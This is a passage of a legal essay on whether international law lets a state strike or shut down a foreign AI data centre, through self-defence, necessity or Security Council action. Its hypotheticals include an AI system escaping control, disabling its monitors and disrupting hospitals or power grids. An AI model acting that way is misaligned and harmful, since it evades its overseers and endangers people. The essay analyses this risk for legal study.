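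Without the gang, the facts are those of version 2, and the number of states with a right of self-defence falls from 120 to none. The harm is the same, but there has been no armed attack, and a request from other states doesn't change that. State V could still destroy the data centre with State H's consent. If State H refused, State V would have no right to strike under Article 51, even if the other 191 UN members all asked it to.

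## Judging whether a feared attack is close enough and well enough proved

In version 1, the company in State H is still training its AI system, and State V fears what the system may do within a year. Even if State V could show that the disaster would be an armed attack, it would still have to justify bombing the data centre before the attack occurs. Lawyers disagree about how early a state may act and how sure it must be.

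### How early a state may act

The strictest reading takes the words "if an armed attack occurs" literally, so a state may use force only once an attack has begun. The state need not wait for casualties, because an attack can begin before it does any damage, as Roscini (2026) points out in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*. A missile in flight is one example. In version 3, State V could respond as soon as State H's military released the system into its networks, even if every hospital was still working.

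The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly developing countries, supports the strict reading. In 2019 its ministers called Article 51 "restrictive", opposed any reinterpretation of it, and condemned "the doctrine of pre-emptive attack". Kevin Jon Heller, in *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025), takes this to mean that an attack must be in progress. The ministers may not have meant to go that far, since they did not discuss whether a state may fire first at an army about to cross its border.

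Many governments and scholars would let that state fire first, because the attack is imminent. They usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River, set it on fire and sent it towards the falls. In 1841 the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted this standard in 1842 but argued that Britain had met it. The rebels were already fighting, so the incident is an awkward precedent for striking first, but Webster's words became the usual test of imminence.

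Supporters of this reading rely on the word "inherent" in Article 51. JUSTICE quotes one of them as saying that the Charter left the older right unchanged, including the right to meet an imminent attack. In 2004 a High-level Panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General agreed that a state may act if an attack is imminent, nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. The Panel said that a government that fears a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Security Council. Its example was a state that acquires the ability to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent.

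After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some lawyers argued that a state may have to act well before an attack is due, because it will not get another chance. Michael Schmitt proposed in 2003 that a state may use force in the "last possible window of opportunity" to stop an attack that is almost certain to come. In 2012, Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published principles on self-defence against armed groups. Under his Principle 8, a state judges imminence by how immediate and probable the attack is, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern, how much harm it would do, and whether a later response could be effective with less damage to others. The second edition of the *Tallinn Manual* (2017) reports that most of its experts also accepted a last-chance test for cyberattacks.

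Far fewer governments have done so. Heller counts Australia, Britain and the United States, and probably Israel since June 2025, and concludes that the test is not customary law. The Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* also finds that only a handful of states and experts hold the wider view, but it finds broad agreement that a state may act on clear evidence of an attack coming in the reasonably near future.

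The broadest position would allow force to prevent a danger that may never become an attack. The George W. Bush administration argued for this before it invaded Iraq in 2003, saying that Iraq might give terrorists weapons of mass destruction. But in its formal letter to the Security Council, it relied mainly on earlier Council resolutions, which suggests that its own lawyers doubted the argument. Roscini finds no basis for preventive force in Article 51 or in the general practice of states. In its 2005 judgment on Uganda's intervention in Congo, the International Court of Justice held that Article 51 does not let a state go beyond the article's strict limits and use force to protect "perceived security interests". Politicians often call force "pre-emptive" whether the danger is imminent or distant, so a reader has to look at the facts they cite.

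The differences are clearer if we change version 1 so that State H's military, instead of a company, starts training the system in January. On 1 April the government decides to release it against State V on 1 June. On 10 April the military plans to copy it to sites that State V cannot reach.

| Reading | When State V could first use force |
|---|---|
| The attack must have begun | 1 June |
| The attack must be imminent | The last days of May |
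| State V must have its last chance to respond | Between 1 and 10 April |
| Prevention is enough | January or earlier |

The dates assume that State V knows all this and has no peaceful way to stop the attack.

### The Osirak reactor

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel claimed anticipatory self-defence, arguing that Iraq intended to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons for use against Israel. It also said it could not wait until the reactor was running, because bombing it then would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israel was in effect making a last-chance argument, two decades before Schmitt proposed the test.

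The Security Council unanimously rejected the claim. In Resolution 487, it condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors had access to its reactor.

The Council did not say which part of the Israeli argument had failed. Britain's representative, borrowing from the *Caroline* letters, said there had been no armed attack and no instant or overwhelming need for self-defence. The American representative, Jeane Kirkpatrick, objected more narrowly that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. The vote is therefore strong evidence that states considered this strike unlawful, but weaker evidence that all of them rejected every use of force before an attack. It is still the precedent State V should worry about most, because Israel had a named enemy that had fought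 it in several wars, while State V would be bombing an unfinished project whose owners have no hostile plans.

In 2007 Israel destroyed another reactor, in Syria. It did not publicly admit this until 2018, so other governments had no legal claim to accept or reject at the time.

### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear and missile sites on 13 June 2025. In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, Danon and Sa'ar (2025) described the operation to the Security Council as a last resort and "the last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. They also relied on Iran's missile attacks in 2024, its support for armed groups and its leaders' calls for Israel's destruction.

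The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025) is the most careful defence of the Israeli position. In it, Schmitt applied his own test, which requires that the enemy intend to attack and be able to, and that the victim have no later chance to defend itself. Iran had no nuclear weapon, and American intelligence had reported in March that it was not building one. Schmitt thought it reasonable to take into account the likelihood that Iran would soon acquire one, because it could assemble a weapon secretly and store it underground. He concluded that Israel had a plausible case, but that an equally plausible case could be made against it, since American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after the strikes.

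Heller objects that Schmitt insisted on actual capability in 2022, when he rejected Russia's justification for invading Ukraine. If the likelihood of acquiring a weapon is enough, Heller asks how likely the acquisition must be and whether "near-term" means a week, a month or a year. The objection is good, and it would apply with more force to AI, where experts cannot agree on what the weapon would look like.

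The United States joined the strikes on Iran on 22 June, and Iran replied by citing the Osirak resolution, according to Eghtesad Online (2025). At the Security Council that day, Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that the American strikes were lawful, and only Israel clearly supported them. Britain said that the United States had acted "to alleviate" the nuclear threat, but did not say whether it had a right to. The G7 leaders had affirmed Israel's right to self-defence a few days earlier, according to Outlook India, but that general statement does not show which test of imminence they accepted.

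On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on a much larger scale, carrying out nearly 900 strikes in twelve hours and killing the Supreme Leader (Khachatryan, *The Best Available Self-Defense*, 2026). President Trump explained the attack by saying that Iran was going to attack first, but the US Mission to the United Nations told the Security Council that the operation was the latest stage of a continuing war and that any judgment of imminence had to take account of decades of Iranian conduct. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *Legal Position* (2026) defended the strikes as pre-emptive self-defence against an imminent threat.

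Most international lawyers who commented disagreed. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) reports that even Schmitt and two colleagues had said beforehand that they saw no justification like the one he had considered in 2025. It adds that the 2025 strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme and a ceasefire had stopped most of the fighting, which made it harder to claim that an attack was imminent or continuing.

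Governments criticised the operation much less harshly than the lawyers did. Spain and Italy rejected its legality, and China and Russia condemned it. But Germany's chancellor said that this was not the time to lecture allies, and the Dutch foreign minister said that international law was not the only way to look at the situation. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from Canada and Australia supporting American action to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Neither statement mentions an armed attack. On 11 March the Council demanded that Iran stop attacking its Gulf neighbours and Jordan, but said nothing about the strikes that began the war.

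These reactions show that governments will sometimes tolerate a strike they cannot defend legally. Belgium's foreign minister admitted that the operation did not comply with international law but still called it justified for global security. Such a statement cannot help create a new right of self-defence, because custom changes only when states accept a practice as lawful. Repeated silence could weaken the old rule over time, and Völkerrechtsblog's *Israel’s Rising Lion* (2025) warns that endorsements without legal reasons may normalise preventive force. State V's friends might therefore not condemn it, but its adviser should not tell it that their silence makes the strike legal. Iran had also fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2024, so even a government that fully accepted the Israeli argument could reject the same argument about a company that has attacked nobody.

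### An attack that nobody has decided on

The last-chance reading seems at first to fit AI well. The company may finish training in March and copy the system to computers all over the world in April, after which no air strike could destroy it. Schmitt had a similar concern about an Iranian bomb hidden underground.

But the lack of a later chance is only one of Schmitt's conditions. He also requires that the attacker have "irrevocably committed itself to attack", and Völkerrechtsblog applies the same condition. In the military variation, State H meets it when its government decides on 1 April to attack. In version 1 there is no such decision, because the company plans to sell a product. The *Tallinn Manual* makes a similar distinction for code hidden in a foreign network. If a state plants the code only to have the option of attacking later, an attack is not yet imminent, but it can become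 imminent once the state decides to use the code.

The chance of an accident is a different kind of uncertainty from doubt about whether a state has ordered an attack. If State V's spies think there is a 10% chance that State H has ordered an attack, an intercepted message might settle whether it has. If State V's scientists think there is a 10% chance that the company will lose control of its system, no intercepted message could turn that risk into an attack, because there is no order to find. Similarly, if an old nuclear power station near a border might melt down, the neighbours can demand that its owner repair it or shut it down, but they would not call the meltdown an imminent armed attack.

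An advocate for State V could cite Bethlehem's Principle 8, which includes both the probability of an attack and the harm it would do, to argue that even a small probability is enough. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, more than most wars have caused. However, Bethlehem uses these factors to decide whether an armed attack is imminent, not whether a disaster counts as an armed attack.

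The advocate could also ask to relax the intent condition, as Schmitt relaxed the capability condition for nuclear weapons. But his reasoning does not apply well here. He argued that if Iran's leaders did not mean their threats, Iran should bear the risk that others would believe them, whereas State H has threatened nobody. And if neither intent nor present capability were required, a state could lawfully bomb almost any foreign laboratory it sincerely feared.

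State V might finally argue that no rule can require it to wait for its own destruction. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons when its "very survival" is at stake. But the Court was discussing which weapons a state may use in extreme self-defence and did not remove the need for an attack. The Just Security essay on the 2026 strikes suggests that some states are reviving a nineteenth-century right of self-preservation, which allowed preventive war. It calls this highly problematic because any state could abuse it. Article 51 does not contain such a right, so State V would do better to admit that it wants a different rule.

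State V's case would be somewhat stronger under either of two changes to the facts. First, State H's military could be doing the training. State V could then look for hostile plans, but the training alone would still be preparation. Lubin's *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* finds that international law barely regulates how states prepare for war in peacetime, including by developing military AI. Second, the company's own tests could show the system planning to escape and shut down power grids. That would look more like a decision to attack, but State V would first have to establish that a machine can be an attacker, which is an untested argument. State V would also have an obvious alternative to bombing the system as long as the company could still delete it.

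### Forecasts and measurements of AI progress

State V estimates the chance of disaster within a year, so it has to show why it expects the disaster that soon. Forecasters disagree widely even about when AI will reach much more ordinary milestones. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, the median expert gave 2050 as the year when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) gave 2047. Both answers assumed that this would happen this century. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. None of these forecasts concerns loss of control, which might happen earlier, later or never.

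Measurements of what AI models can do are more useful than opinions, but they don't measure how close an attack is. METR, which tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. In November 2026 it reported that this "time horizon" was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set. Another year at that pace would increase the figure about tenfold, to roughly 270 hours. State V could use this to show that it may have little time to negotiate.

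The trend in the length of tasks that AI models can complete would not give a date for the disaster. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% although the model was the same, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring the length of tasks that models complete 99% of the time would require many more test tasks, and models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic. A METR researcher admitted in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that forecasts made in January for the whole year already looked much too conservative a month later. Errors of this kind mean that the danger may be closer or further away than expected, which gives State V a reason to hurry and State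 H a reason to doubt any particular date.

Evidence about the company's own system would persuade other governments more than any general trend. State V should look for records of escape attempts, tests in which the system disabled its monitors, and proof that the company knew about these problems and carried on. These facts could show that the danger is real and near, but not that anyone had decided to attack State V.

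### Changing the 10% estimate

When a government is told "10%", the number affects the legal answer to only some questions. The table compares two things the figure could mean, the chance of an accident at the company or the chance that State H has decided to attack with the system.

| Estimate | Chance of an accident | Chance that State H has decided to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | No attack to anticipate, but State H should look into a credible warning | Far too uncertain for force |
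| 10% | No attack to anticipate, but State H has to take stricter precautions | Still too uncertain; State V can demand an explanation and strengthen its defences |
| 50% | No attack to anticipate, but State H would find it hard to justify letting the training continue | Arguable, at most, for the few states that accept the last-chance test |

The first column changes because the care that a state must take depends partly on how probable and serious the harm is. A higher probability would also make it easier to persuade the Security Council, and would strengthen a plea of necessity, which does not require an attacker. But State V's claim under Article 51 is no better at 50%, or even 99%, than at 1%, because the state would still be predicting an accident.

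In the other column, the probability matters to self-defence itself, although no court has set a required percentage. Schmitt's original test requires an attack that is "almost certainly" coming, and a 50% chance falls short of that. Heller asks whether the standard should be the balance of probabilities or clear and convincing evidence, and exactly 50% does not meet even the lower standard. A state that follows Bethlehem might accept less certainty if the attack would kill millions. But it would be taking a serious risk, because a state that claims self-defence has to prove the attack, which the United States failed to do in the Oil Platforms case.

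### Force as a last resort

A state that can prove an imminent attack may still have to hold back, because it may use force only if it has no reasonable alternative. Roscini treats imminence as an indicator that no such alternative exists. When an attack is minutes away, diplomacy is probably useless, but a government that expects an attack in a year has to explain why it could not use the time. Webster similarly said in 1841 that Britain had to show that warning the people on the *Caroline* would have been impracticable or useless.

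In version 1, State V should send State H its evidence and ask it to suspend the training. It could offer to send its own engineers to examine the system, propose an inspection by a neutral body, or offer to pay for the delay. If State H refused, State V could restrict exports of the chips and equipment the company needs, impose sanctions, or, if State H had broken a legal duty, take countermeasures. It could also go to the Security Council. State V need not try a step that would clearly fail. As Roscini explains, the law requires only that a state could reasonably expect the peaceful options not to work. But State V should record why it skipped a step, since the International Court of Justice treats necessity as an objective test that leaves no room for the state's own discretion.

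The strikes on Iran show how states can disagree about whether peaceful measures have been exhausted. Trump had given Iran 60 days to make a deal, and Israel attacked on the 61st, two days before the next round of talks. The US Mission to the United Nations defended the American strikes in its letter of 27 June, saying that peaceful measures were exhausted and that Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith. After the 2026 strikes, according to the United Nations, Iran told the Security Council that the United States had betrayed diplomacy for the second time during negotiations.

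The same rule limits a state after an attack. If State H's military released the system in version 3 and then shut it down, State V could not bomb the data centre months later as punishment. It would need good reason to expect another release. State V's force must also be proportionate, which is difficult to judge before an attack because State V needs a reasonable idea of what the attack would involve. In version 1, State V's scientists cannot say what the system would do after escaping, so the state cannot easily show that destroying one building would be enough, or that it would not be excessive.

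### Relying on AI to predict an attack

State V's scientists may have used AI to produce their 10% estimate, and its generals may want to use it to determine when to strike. Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, would go further than most lawyers and let such systems authorise force against threats that are not yet imminent. They compare the system to a chess engine that calculates the whole game in advance. They argue that if the system can predict in 2021 that a state will have no peaceful option left in 2029, the state should be able to act in 2021 when that would do less harm. They admit this is controversial. Even their proposal assumes that the future threat is a grave use of force, so it would not cover an accident.

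Roscini answers that they mistake probability for certainty. A crisis between states, unlike chess, is not limited to two players and a fixed set of moves. A system would also have relatively few armed attacks since 1945 to learn from, and these differ greatly from one another. The problem is worse for State V because the kind of AI catastrophe it fears has never happened. Even if a state could use a system to prove that an attack was inevitable at some distant date, it would still have to show that it could not prevent the attack peacefully in the meantime.

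Roscini thinks AI could help with these decisions by searching intelligence reports faster than analysts can and testing whether sanctions or negotiations might work. But it may also mistake unusual network activity for the start of an attack, or an enemy may feed it false data. Officials with only minutes to decide may approve whatever it recommends. Roscini therefore wants people to keep control of the decision, and argues that a system reporting a 90% likelihood of attack should also give its grounds. State V's scientists should likewise give the grounds for their 10% estimate, so that State H and other governments can check the reasoning before anyone considers force.

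## Using force against a hazard that has no attacker

In version 2, nobody is directing the escaped AI system, so State V has no claim under Article 51 and its adviser must look for another rule that would excuse a strike on the servers. The most promising is the plea of necessity, in Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility. A state that pleads necessity concedes that it did not comply with an obligation, but argues that it had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The state it harmed need not have done anything wrong, so the plea fits an accident much better than self-defence does.

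Lawyers are wary of the plea of necessity because governments have abused it. When Germany occupied Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, its chancellor told parliament that "necessity knows no law". The International Law Commission calls this perhaps the classic case of abuse. It worded Article 25 negatively, so that a state may not plead necessity unless it meets every condition.

### The conditions of the plea

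State V must be protecting an essential interest, either its own or that of the international community as a whole. Governments have pleaded necessity to protect interests such as the environment and the safety of civilians, so keeping hospitals running would easily qualify.

The interest must face a grave and imminent peril. According to the commentary, the peril must be "objectively established and not merely apprehended as possible", and the state that fears it is not the sole judge. The International Court of Justice applied this condition to Hungary in 1997. Hungary had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build a system of dams on the Danube, then stopped work because it feared environmental damage. The Court accepted that necessity is part of customary law but rejected Hungary's plea. But it said that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable.

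Breaking the rule must also be the only way to protect the interest. The plea fails if there is any lawful alternative, including working through international organisations, even if the alternative costs more or is less convenient. This condition is at least as strict as the requirement of last resort in self-defence.

The act also must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state whose rights it infringes, or of the international community. State V therefore has to weigh State H's interests as well as its own and reach an assessment that an outsider would find reasonable.

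State V also loses the plea if it contributed substantially to the danger, as Hungary did. This could matter a great deal for AI, because State V may have sold the company its chips, financed it or drawn State H into a race. In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1618th meeting* (1980), Ago asked whether it was fair to deny every excuse to a state that had merely contributed to the extreme danger it faced, for example through lax financial policy. The Commission kept the stricter rule, although a minor contribution does not bar the plea.

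Distress and force majeure are related excuses, but neither would help State V. Distress covers an official who breaks a rule to save his own life or the lives of people in his care, such as a pilot who enters foreign airspace to escape a storm. It does not cover general emergencies. Force majeure requires that compliance be impossible, as when the storm blows the aircraft across the border, so it would not excuse an air strike that a government chose to order.

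### The bombing of the Torrey Canyon

In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker carrying 119,000 tons of crude oil, ran aground on rocks off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. Nearly 30,000 tons leaked in the first two days. Britain tried detergents, with little effect, and then supported a salvage firm's attempt to refloat the ship. On 26 and 27 March the tanker broke into three pieces and lost another 30,000 tons. The salvage firm gave up, and on 28 March Britain began to bomb the wreck, burning nearly all the remaining oil (International Law Commission 1980).

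Neither the private parties nor their governments protested the bombing, and nobody had objected while Britain was still considering whether to destroy the ship. Britain gave no legal justification, but stressed that the danger was extreme and that it had tried everything else first. The Commission concluded that necessity would have made the bombing lawful even if the owner had resisted it.

Britain's 1967 bombing of the wrecked tanker Torrey Canyon is the best precedent for using military means against a hazard with no attacker, but it differs from State V's case in important ways. The tanker lay on the high seas, its owner seemed to have abandoned it, and the bombs did not fall on any state's territory. Ago remarked that nobody had needed to ask whether Britain's interest in avoiding serious pollution outweighed the flag state's interest in preserving a wreck. The closest AI equivalent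 would be bombing an abandoned barge of servers drifting on the high seas, whereas State V's target is a working data centre in one of State H's cities.

In 1969, governments adopted a convention that allows a coastal state to take necessary measures on the high seas against a grave and imminent danger of oil pollution after a maritime casualty. The state must normally consult the flag state first, keep its measures proportionate, and pay for any damage beyond what was reasonably necessary. The drafters did not have to classify an oil slick as an attack. A treaty on escaped AI systems could likewise specify who may shut down which servers, after what warning and at whose expense, without mentioning self-defence, though it would bind only the states that joined it.

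An asteroid heading for Earth would be an even clearer case of a hazard with no attacker, but the comparison does not help State V justify bombing State H. An asteroid belongs to no state, so deflecting it is not force against anyone. A state that deflected it with a nuclear explosion would break the 1963 treaty banning such explosions in space, if it was a party, and could plead necessity for that breach. The Commission accepted in 1980 that the plea can apply in outer space.

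### The minesweeping in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and more than forty sailors died. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders*, Britain then told Albania it intended to sweep the channel for mines, and Albania refused consent unless the operation stayed outside its territorial waters. The Royal Navy swept those waters anyway on 12 and 13 November.

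Britain later argued that it had intervened to secure the mines as evidence for an international tribunal, and that the sweep was a form of self-protection or self-help. The International Court of Justice rejected both arguments in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). It called the alleged right of intervention "the manifestation of a policy of force" and added that a right to intervene for evidence would in practice belong only to the most powerful states. The Court held unanimously that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty, but the only remedy it gave Albania was a declaration saying so.

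The Court also held Albania responsible for the explosions, by eleven votes to five, without finding that it had laid the mines. Nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, so Albania had a duty to make the minefield known. The Spectator (1949) reported that the judges found Albania had attempted nothing to prevent the disaster and was liable to pay compensation. By analogy, if State H learns that an AI system has escaped from one of its data centres, it should warn other states immediately, even if the government had nothing to do with the escape.

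State V may find itself in much the same position as Britain, with citizens dead and a host that gave no warning and refuses to let anyone in. After *Corfu Channel*, it cannot argue that these facts alone entitle it to enter State H's territory. The judgment does not rule out a plea of necessity, because Britain relied on intervention and self-help instead. Britain would have struggled to meet the conditions for necessity anyway, since it swept the channel three weeks after the explosions and could have kept its ships away in the meantime. The Court's rejection of Britain's argument that it could enter to collect evidence is more directly relevant. State V would have to make the same argument if it sent a team into State H to copy the system's logs and prove its case.

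### The ban on force as a peremptory norm

Article 26 is the main obstacle to pleading necessity for an air strike. Under it, none of the excuses in the Articles can cover the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states may not set it aside even by agreement. A government cannot plead necessity for genocide or torture, for example. If the whole ban on force is peremptory, State V cannot plead necessity for a missile strike either.

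Most lawyers accept that the ban on force is peremptory at least in its core, the prohibition of aggression. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice quoted an earlier statement by the International Law Commission that the Charter's ban on force is a "conspicuous example" of a peremptory rule. But the Commission's 2001 commentary lists aggression, rather than all use of force, among the clearly recognised peremptory norms, and so does the non-exhaustive list attached to its conclusions on peremptory norms (International Law Commission, 2022). State V can therefore argue that some force breaches Article 2(4) without amounting to aggression, and that necessity can excuse it.

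An air strike would be hard to fit into that category. The General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression lists bombardment of another state's territory as an example of aggression, although it allows the Security Council to decide that an incident was not grave enough to qualify. The Definition also provides that "no consideration of whatever nature" can justify aggression. State V would have to argue that one missile, aimed at one building to stop a disaster, is too limited to be aggression.

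### Ago's distinction between aggression and lesser force

Ago thought a state could sometimes plead necessity for force that falls short of aggression. The Commission's 1980 report, which adopted a revised version of his article on necessity, describes limited operations on foreign territory that might qualify. Its examples include pursuing a criminal gang across a border, rescuing people from hostile forces, and neutralising "a source of troubles" that threatens to spread across the frontier. In each example, the danger comes from or exists in a state that is unwilling or unable to avert it, and the operation is limited in duration and means. State V's argument in version 2 would closely match these examples.

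Both the report and Ago also use the example of a fire near a border. If a forest fire in State H is about to spread into State V, and State H has neither the time nor the equipment to put it out, State V may cross the border to fight it. Ago argued that excluding the plea for all force short of aggression would go too far, because a state could then not enter its neighbour's territory even to remove a danger of fire. But firefighters who cross a border with hoses are not obviously using force, so we can't infer much from the example about whether necessity could justify bombing. At the same meeting, Ago said members had agreed that necessity could "in no event justify recourse to armed force". His two remarks are consistent only if he was thinking of minor coercive acts when he defended the plea.

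The Commission did not resolve whether the Charter excludes the plea for all uses of force. In 1980 it left that question to other bodies. In its 2001 commentary, it wrote that Article 25 is not meant to cover conduct that other rules already regulate, and gave the use of force as a particularly important example. On that reading, State V's plea fails even if an air strike is not aggression, because the Charter's rules already determine which dangers justify force.

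### Scholars and governments

Corten rejects the plea of necessity for any force that Article 2(4) forbids, because he considers the whole ban peremptory. But he also argues that minor coercive acts, such as some police operations, are not "force" under Article 2(4). They may violate the other state's sovereignty, but necessity can in principle excuse that violation. Christian Schaller, in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, also denies that necessity gives states a separate legal basis for force. Tsagourias treats the rules on force as a special regime, distinct from the law of state responsibility, and sees necessity as the source of those rules. If he is right, State V would need permission under those rules and could not rely on Article 25 as an excuse.

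Vidmar is more favourable to the plea, arguing that necessity could excuse humanitarian intervention and perhaps even anticipatory self-defence as the lesser evil. In *use of force as a plea of necessity*, Vidmar adds that some uses of force that lawyers have often classified as self-defence belong under Article 25. Kajtár (2021) writes in *On Necessity as a Legal Basis in Counter-Terrorism Operations* that lawyers often make a similar argument for strikes on terrorist groups in another state's territory. Green has questioned whether the whole ban on force is peremptory. State V can cite these writers to show that the question is unsettled, but it would still have to explain why bombing a data centre is not aggression.

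State V can find little support in government practice. The Commission regards the burning of the *Caroline* in 1837 as really a case of necessity, but the law on force was quite different then. In 1980 it knew of only one government, Belgium, that had pleaded necessity since the Second World War for violating another state's territory. Belgium sent paratroopers to the Congo in 1960 and said it was protecting Belgians and other Europeans from mutineers. Security Council members argued about the facts, but none took a position on the principle. Israel relied on self-defence for its 1976 hostage rescue at Entebbe, and West Germany relied on consent for a similar raid at Mogadishu the next year.

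Belgium pleaded necessity again in 1999, when it defended NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia before the International Court of Justice. The Court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. The Commission suggested that governments may have preferred arguments other than necessity because they doubted they could meet its strict conditions. Whatever the reason, two pleas by the same government are far too few to establish a customary rule.

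### A cyber operation instead of an air strike

State V may be able to stop the system without using force, since most governments would probably not treat a remote shutdown as force if it did no physical damage. The operation may still violate State H's sovereignty or the rule against intervention, but neither is on the Commission's lists of peremptory norms, so Article 26 probably does not block a plea of necessity. The *Tallinn Manual* accepts that a state may plead necessity for a cyber operation and leaves open whether the plea can cover force. Germany and the Netherlands have also said that necessity can excuse a cyber operation under strict conditions.

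The choice of method also affects State H's interests. State H loses little if State V turns off one company's machines for a day and can turn them back on. A missile would probably kill the people in the building and destroy everything in it. A shutdown could still kill patients if the same servers run State H's ambulance service, and enough deaths would make the shutdown a use of force. State V therefore needs to know what else the servers do before it acts.

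### The three versions

In version 1, State V can plead necessity without an attack, but it would still very probably lose. It could argue that a peril is by definition something that has not happened yet, and that the Commission accepted in 1980 that an imminent danger need not be inevitable. State H would answer that a 10% estimate by State V's own scientists describes a peril "merely apprehended as possible". The estimate would at least have to hold up under review by scientists outside State V.

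Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, find no scientific consensus on how likely AI is to cause human extinction. They conclude that states already have a duty to reduce the risk through regulation, because under the precautionary principle a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious and irreversible harm. State V could use this argument to press State H to regulate the company, but not to prove necessity, because a duty to regulate one's own industry under uncertainty does not imply a right to attack another state's. State V's plea of necessity would fail in any case as long as State H could order the company to stop, because neither a cyber operation nor an air strike would then be the only way to avert the danger.

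In version 2 the peril is certain, because patients are already dying. State V should first ask State H to cut the power. If State H does so, State V needs no excuse. If State H refuses, or cannot reach the machines in time, State V may have no other way to act, as in the forest fire example. State V would also need evidence that shutting down these servers would help even though copies are running elsewhere.

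State V has a good argument about State H's interests in version 2, because stopping the system would save State H's hospitals too. Ago made a similar point about Russia's 1893 ban on seal hunting in part of the high seas, which would normally have been unlawful but was meant to save a herd of fur seals from extermination. He observed that losing the herd would also have harmed the other states concerned. State V's argument is strong for a temporary shutdown but weaker for an air strike that kills State H's citizens without its consent.

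In version 3, State V can act in self-defence against State H if the harm is grave enough, so it does not need to plead necessity. But if State H's system has spread to servers in a third state that has attacked nobody, State V could plead necessity to justify a cyber operation against those servers, provided that the third state would not or could not shut them down itself.

| Version | Cyber operation that shuts down the servers without force | Air strike on the data centre |
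|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails while State H can stop the training | Fails for the same reason, and Article 26 very probably bars it |
| 2 | Good case if State H does not act in time and the shutdown would help | Article 26 very probably bars it, even if State V meets the other conditions |
| 3, servers in State H | State V can rely on self-defence | State V can rely on self-defence |
| 3, servers in a third state | Same as version 2 | Necessity very probably fails; State V would need the unwilling or unable test |

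In every version, State V must also show that it did not contribute substantially to the danger.

### What the acting state owes afterwards

State V must prove its excuse, and the excuse lasts only as long as the danger. Once engineers have contained the system, State V must leave State H's networks, even if it wants to keep watching for another escape. It may also have to compensate State H for material losses. Otherwise, as the Commission points out, a state could make an innocent neighbour pay for its defence. Hungary accepted in the Danube case that necessity would not remove its duty to compensate its partner. State V would therefore be wise to offer compensation when it acts, especially if State H did nothing wrong.

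State H's right to respond depends on what kind of excuse necessity is. Ago thought that a state could not take real countermeasures against an act excused by necessity, because the act would not be wrongful. Vidmar thinks the act is still wrongful and that necessity only reduces the responsibility for it. On that view, State H might still be entitled to take countermeasures against State V, even after a court had accepted the plea of necessity.

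## Taking the danger to the Security Council

The plea of necessity probably cannot cover an air strike on State H, but the Security Council can authorise one. Under Article 39 a threat to the peace is enough, so State V would not have to show that anyone had attacked it, that anyone meant harm, or that the system's acts were State H's own. The Council could therefore act in version 2, where patients are dying and there is no attacker. It could also act in version 1, because a threat to the peace can exist before any harm occurs.

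The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. In 1995 the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia called it "more of a political concept" than aggression, and held that the Council has wide discretion but must stay within the Charter's purposes and principles. In December 1992 the Council found that the human tragedy in Somalia was a threat to the peace and authorised force to get food aid past armed gangs, although Somalia had attacked nobody. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, it found that a general danger, the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, was a threat to the peace, and required every state to pass laws that keep these weapons from non-state actors. The Council could likewise require every state to license large training runs or report escaped AI systems.

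### From a complaint to an authorisation

Any member of the United Nations can bring a dangerous situation to the Council under Article 35, so State V does not need a seat on it. The Secretary-General can do the same under Article 99, as António Guterres did over Gaza in December 2023. Guterres might be receptive if State V asked him to do so. In September 2026 he named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

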